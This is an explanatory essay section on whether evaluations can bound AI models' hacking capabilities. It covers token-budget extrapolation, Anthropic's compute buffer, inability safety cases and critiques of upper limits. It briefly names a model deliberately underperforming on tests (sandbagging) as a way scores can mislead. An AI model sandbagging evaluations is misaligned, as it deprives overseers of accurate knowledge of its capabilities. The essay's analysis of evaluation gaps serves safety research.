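Evaluators can also extend the curve that relates success to the token budget. In the earlier example, a model succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens and gains about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Extending the curve gives a success rate of about 48% at 500 million tokens and 100% at roughly 400 billion. Evaluators can use this formula to predict success at larger budgets, but not to estimate an upper limit below 100%, because it doesn't show where a real model would level off.

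Ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the sample size. If the same limit applies to token budgets, a test that stops at 50 million tokens supports a forecast up to about 100 million.

Shorter forecasts can fail too. Ten minutes into the run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had reached 70.5% of the code, and Böhme's formula predicted it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point, and Böhme attributes the miss to the way AFL learns. This error arose without any change to the tool or the program, so an evaluator should expect larger errors when the scaffold changes.

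### Anthropic's compute buffer

A developer that can't find a model's maximum capability can instead leave a safety margin and act before the model appears dangerous. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable model without any improvements in training methods. It aimed for the tests to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

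A model that just missed the trigger would have four times as much effective compute by the next test, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But if the testers had overlooked a technique worth a fivefold increase in effective compute, someone using it would reach the dangerous level after the model's effective compute had grown by only 20%, long before the next test.

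A fivefold gain is plausible. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above five, though few of their data came from hacking. Anthropic planned to use nearly its best elicitation methods and to test every three months for improvements in tools and further training, but it conceded that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". If it later found it had underestimated a deployed model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and investigate existing uses.

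Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026. The main text of the July 2026 update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes a compute buffer. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety when a model reaches certain thresholds, and it commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic explains that it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

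None of the thresholds in the update is specifically about hacking. The 2023 policy had none either, but it included a plan to develop hacking tests later.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than making promises the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An argument is more flexible than a fixed factor of six, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has left enough room for error.

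Another weakness of margins, Barnett and Thiergart point out, is that they rely on warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability does. A better elicitation method could bring out both at once, so a model could go from apparently harmless to dangerous without anyone retraining it.

### Arguing that a model cannot do serious harm

Other industries use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied it to hacking. Their version is an inability argument, which holds that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it can't do enough harm even without safeguards. It has five main steps:

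1. Identify the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm. For example, a model might help a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security worker could.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for the attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges.
3. Set a threshold score for each skill level, ideally by testing people at that level.
4. Test the model in several ways, both on its own and with people using it.
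5. Show that it stayed below the threshold and that the testers drew out all the ability relevant to that attacker.

Nobody can write tests in advance for unfamiliar kinds of attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. They acknowledge that this does not work for open-weight models.

A weakness of the first step is its assumption that a model that fails at the easiest attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. In AISLE's tests, the ranking of models changed completely from task to task, so a model may fail at some supposedly easy tasks and succeed at some hard ones. Developers can reduce this problem by testing more kinds of attack.

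The last step is the weakest. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons for a misleadingly low score: the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed. To rule out the first, testers should ideally keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until no known method is likely to bring a large gain. This doesn't account for methods invented later. They also offer no evidence for the template's assumption that these two reasons cover every important source of error.

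Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some groups keep their improvements secret and that a government may have better training data than the evaluators. They suggest conservative thresholds, but these add another safety margin of unknown size. They also leave open how many test set-ups are enough, and describe such uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases. They aimed to make developers' existing reasoning explicit so that others could criticise it, and their template does that well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, does not claim that the argument would be sufficient or sound.

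*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that in other industries a safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. For an AI model, this would mean reopening the case when a much better scaffold appears.

Developers also can no longer argue that the strongest models are too weak to do harm. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest risk level for hacking, so it has to argue instead that its safeguards work. Inability arguments matter more for less capable models, especially open-weight ones.

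### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit, however thorough they are. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do, so a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A model might also be partly competent at several skills an attack needs and pick up the rest during the task. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already listed abilities unknown to researchers as a limitation of testing.

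Software researchers have had a similar argument about ordinary testing. Böhme recounts the computer scientist John Rushby's objection that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly from one point to the next, but software can behave completely differently on two almost identical inputs. Rushby therefore saw little justification for extrapolating from one input to the other. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods do not require smooth behaviour, and that typical programs do not resemble the extreme counterexamples critics construct.

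Failures carry measurable information, since thirty failures in a scaffold put an upper limit on the model's likely success rate in that scaffold. But Böhme's statistics don't cover what happens when somebody changes the scaffold or trains the model further, which is Barnett and Thiergart's main concern.

Some upper limits are uncontroversial. Anthropic's 2023 policy gives a language model from 2018 and an AI trained only to play chess as examples of systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. Few people would need extensive hacking tests to agree, because they know roughly what such systems are and how developers trained them. That knowledge helps much less with a large general-purpose model.

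Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to know only what attackers can get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Evaluators could in principle find this out by being better at elicitation than attackers, but Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this. They also warn that attackers will be on nearly the same footing as evaluators if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights.

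A narrower limit would cover what a model could do for a particular kind of attacker over a particular period, rather than the most it could ever do. Evaluators might be able to estimate such a limit for amateurs over the next few months. Estimating one for an intelligence service is much harder, because its methods are secret. An open-weight model can be used indefinitely, so its limit would have to cover scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet.

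### Checks against later scaffolds

None of these works reports checking its method against a scaffold built later. Böhme compared forecasts with later parts of the same AFL run, and Jones and colleagues compared theirs with more requests from the same generator. The inability template and Anthropic's buffer came without an experiment testing whether their margins were large enough.

The Incalmo study suggests what such a check could find, although its researchers ran both set-ups themselves and were not testing an upper limit. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on three of the 40 networks in the plain set-up, which would give a 95% upper limit of about 18% on its success rate if the networks were a random sample. With Incalmo, the same model succeeded on more than 90% of them. The 18% limit is calculated correctly, but it applies only to the plain set-up.

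It would be fairly easy to check estimated limits properly on open-weight models, because old versions remain available. Evaluators could calculate a limit using only the scaffolds that existed when a model came out, then test the same model in the best scaffolds from a year later. Repeating this for many models would show how often the limits held and how large a margin would have been enough. The next scaffold could still bring a larger improvement than any seen in these tests.
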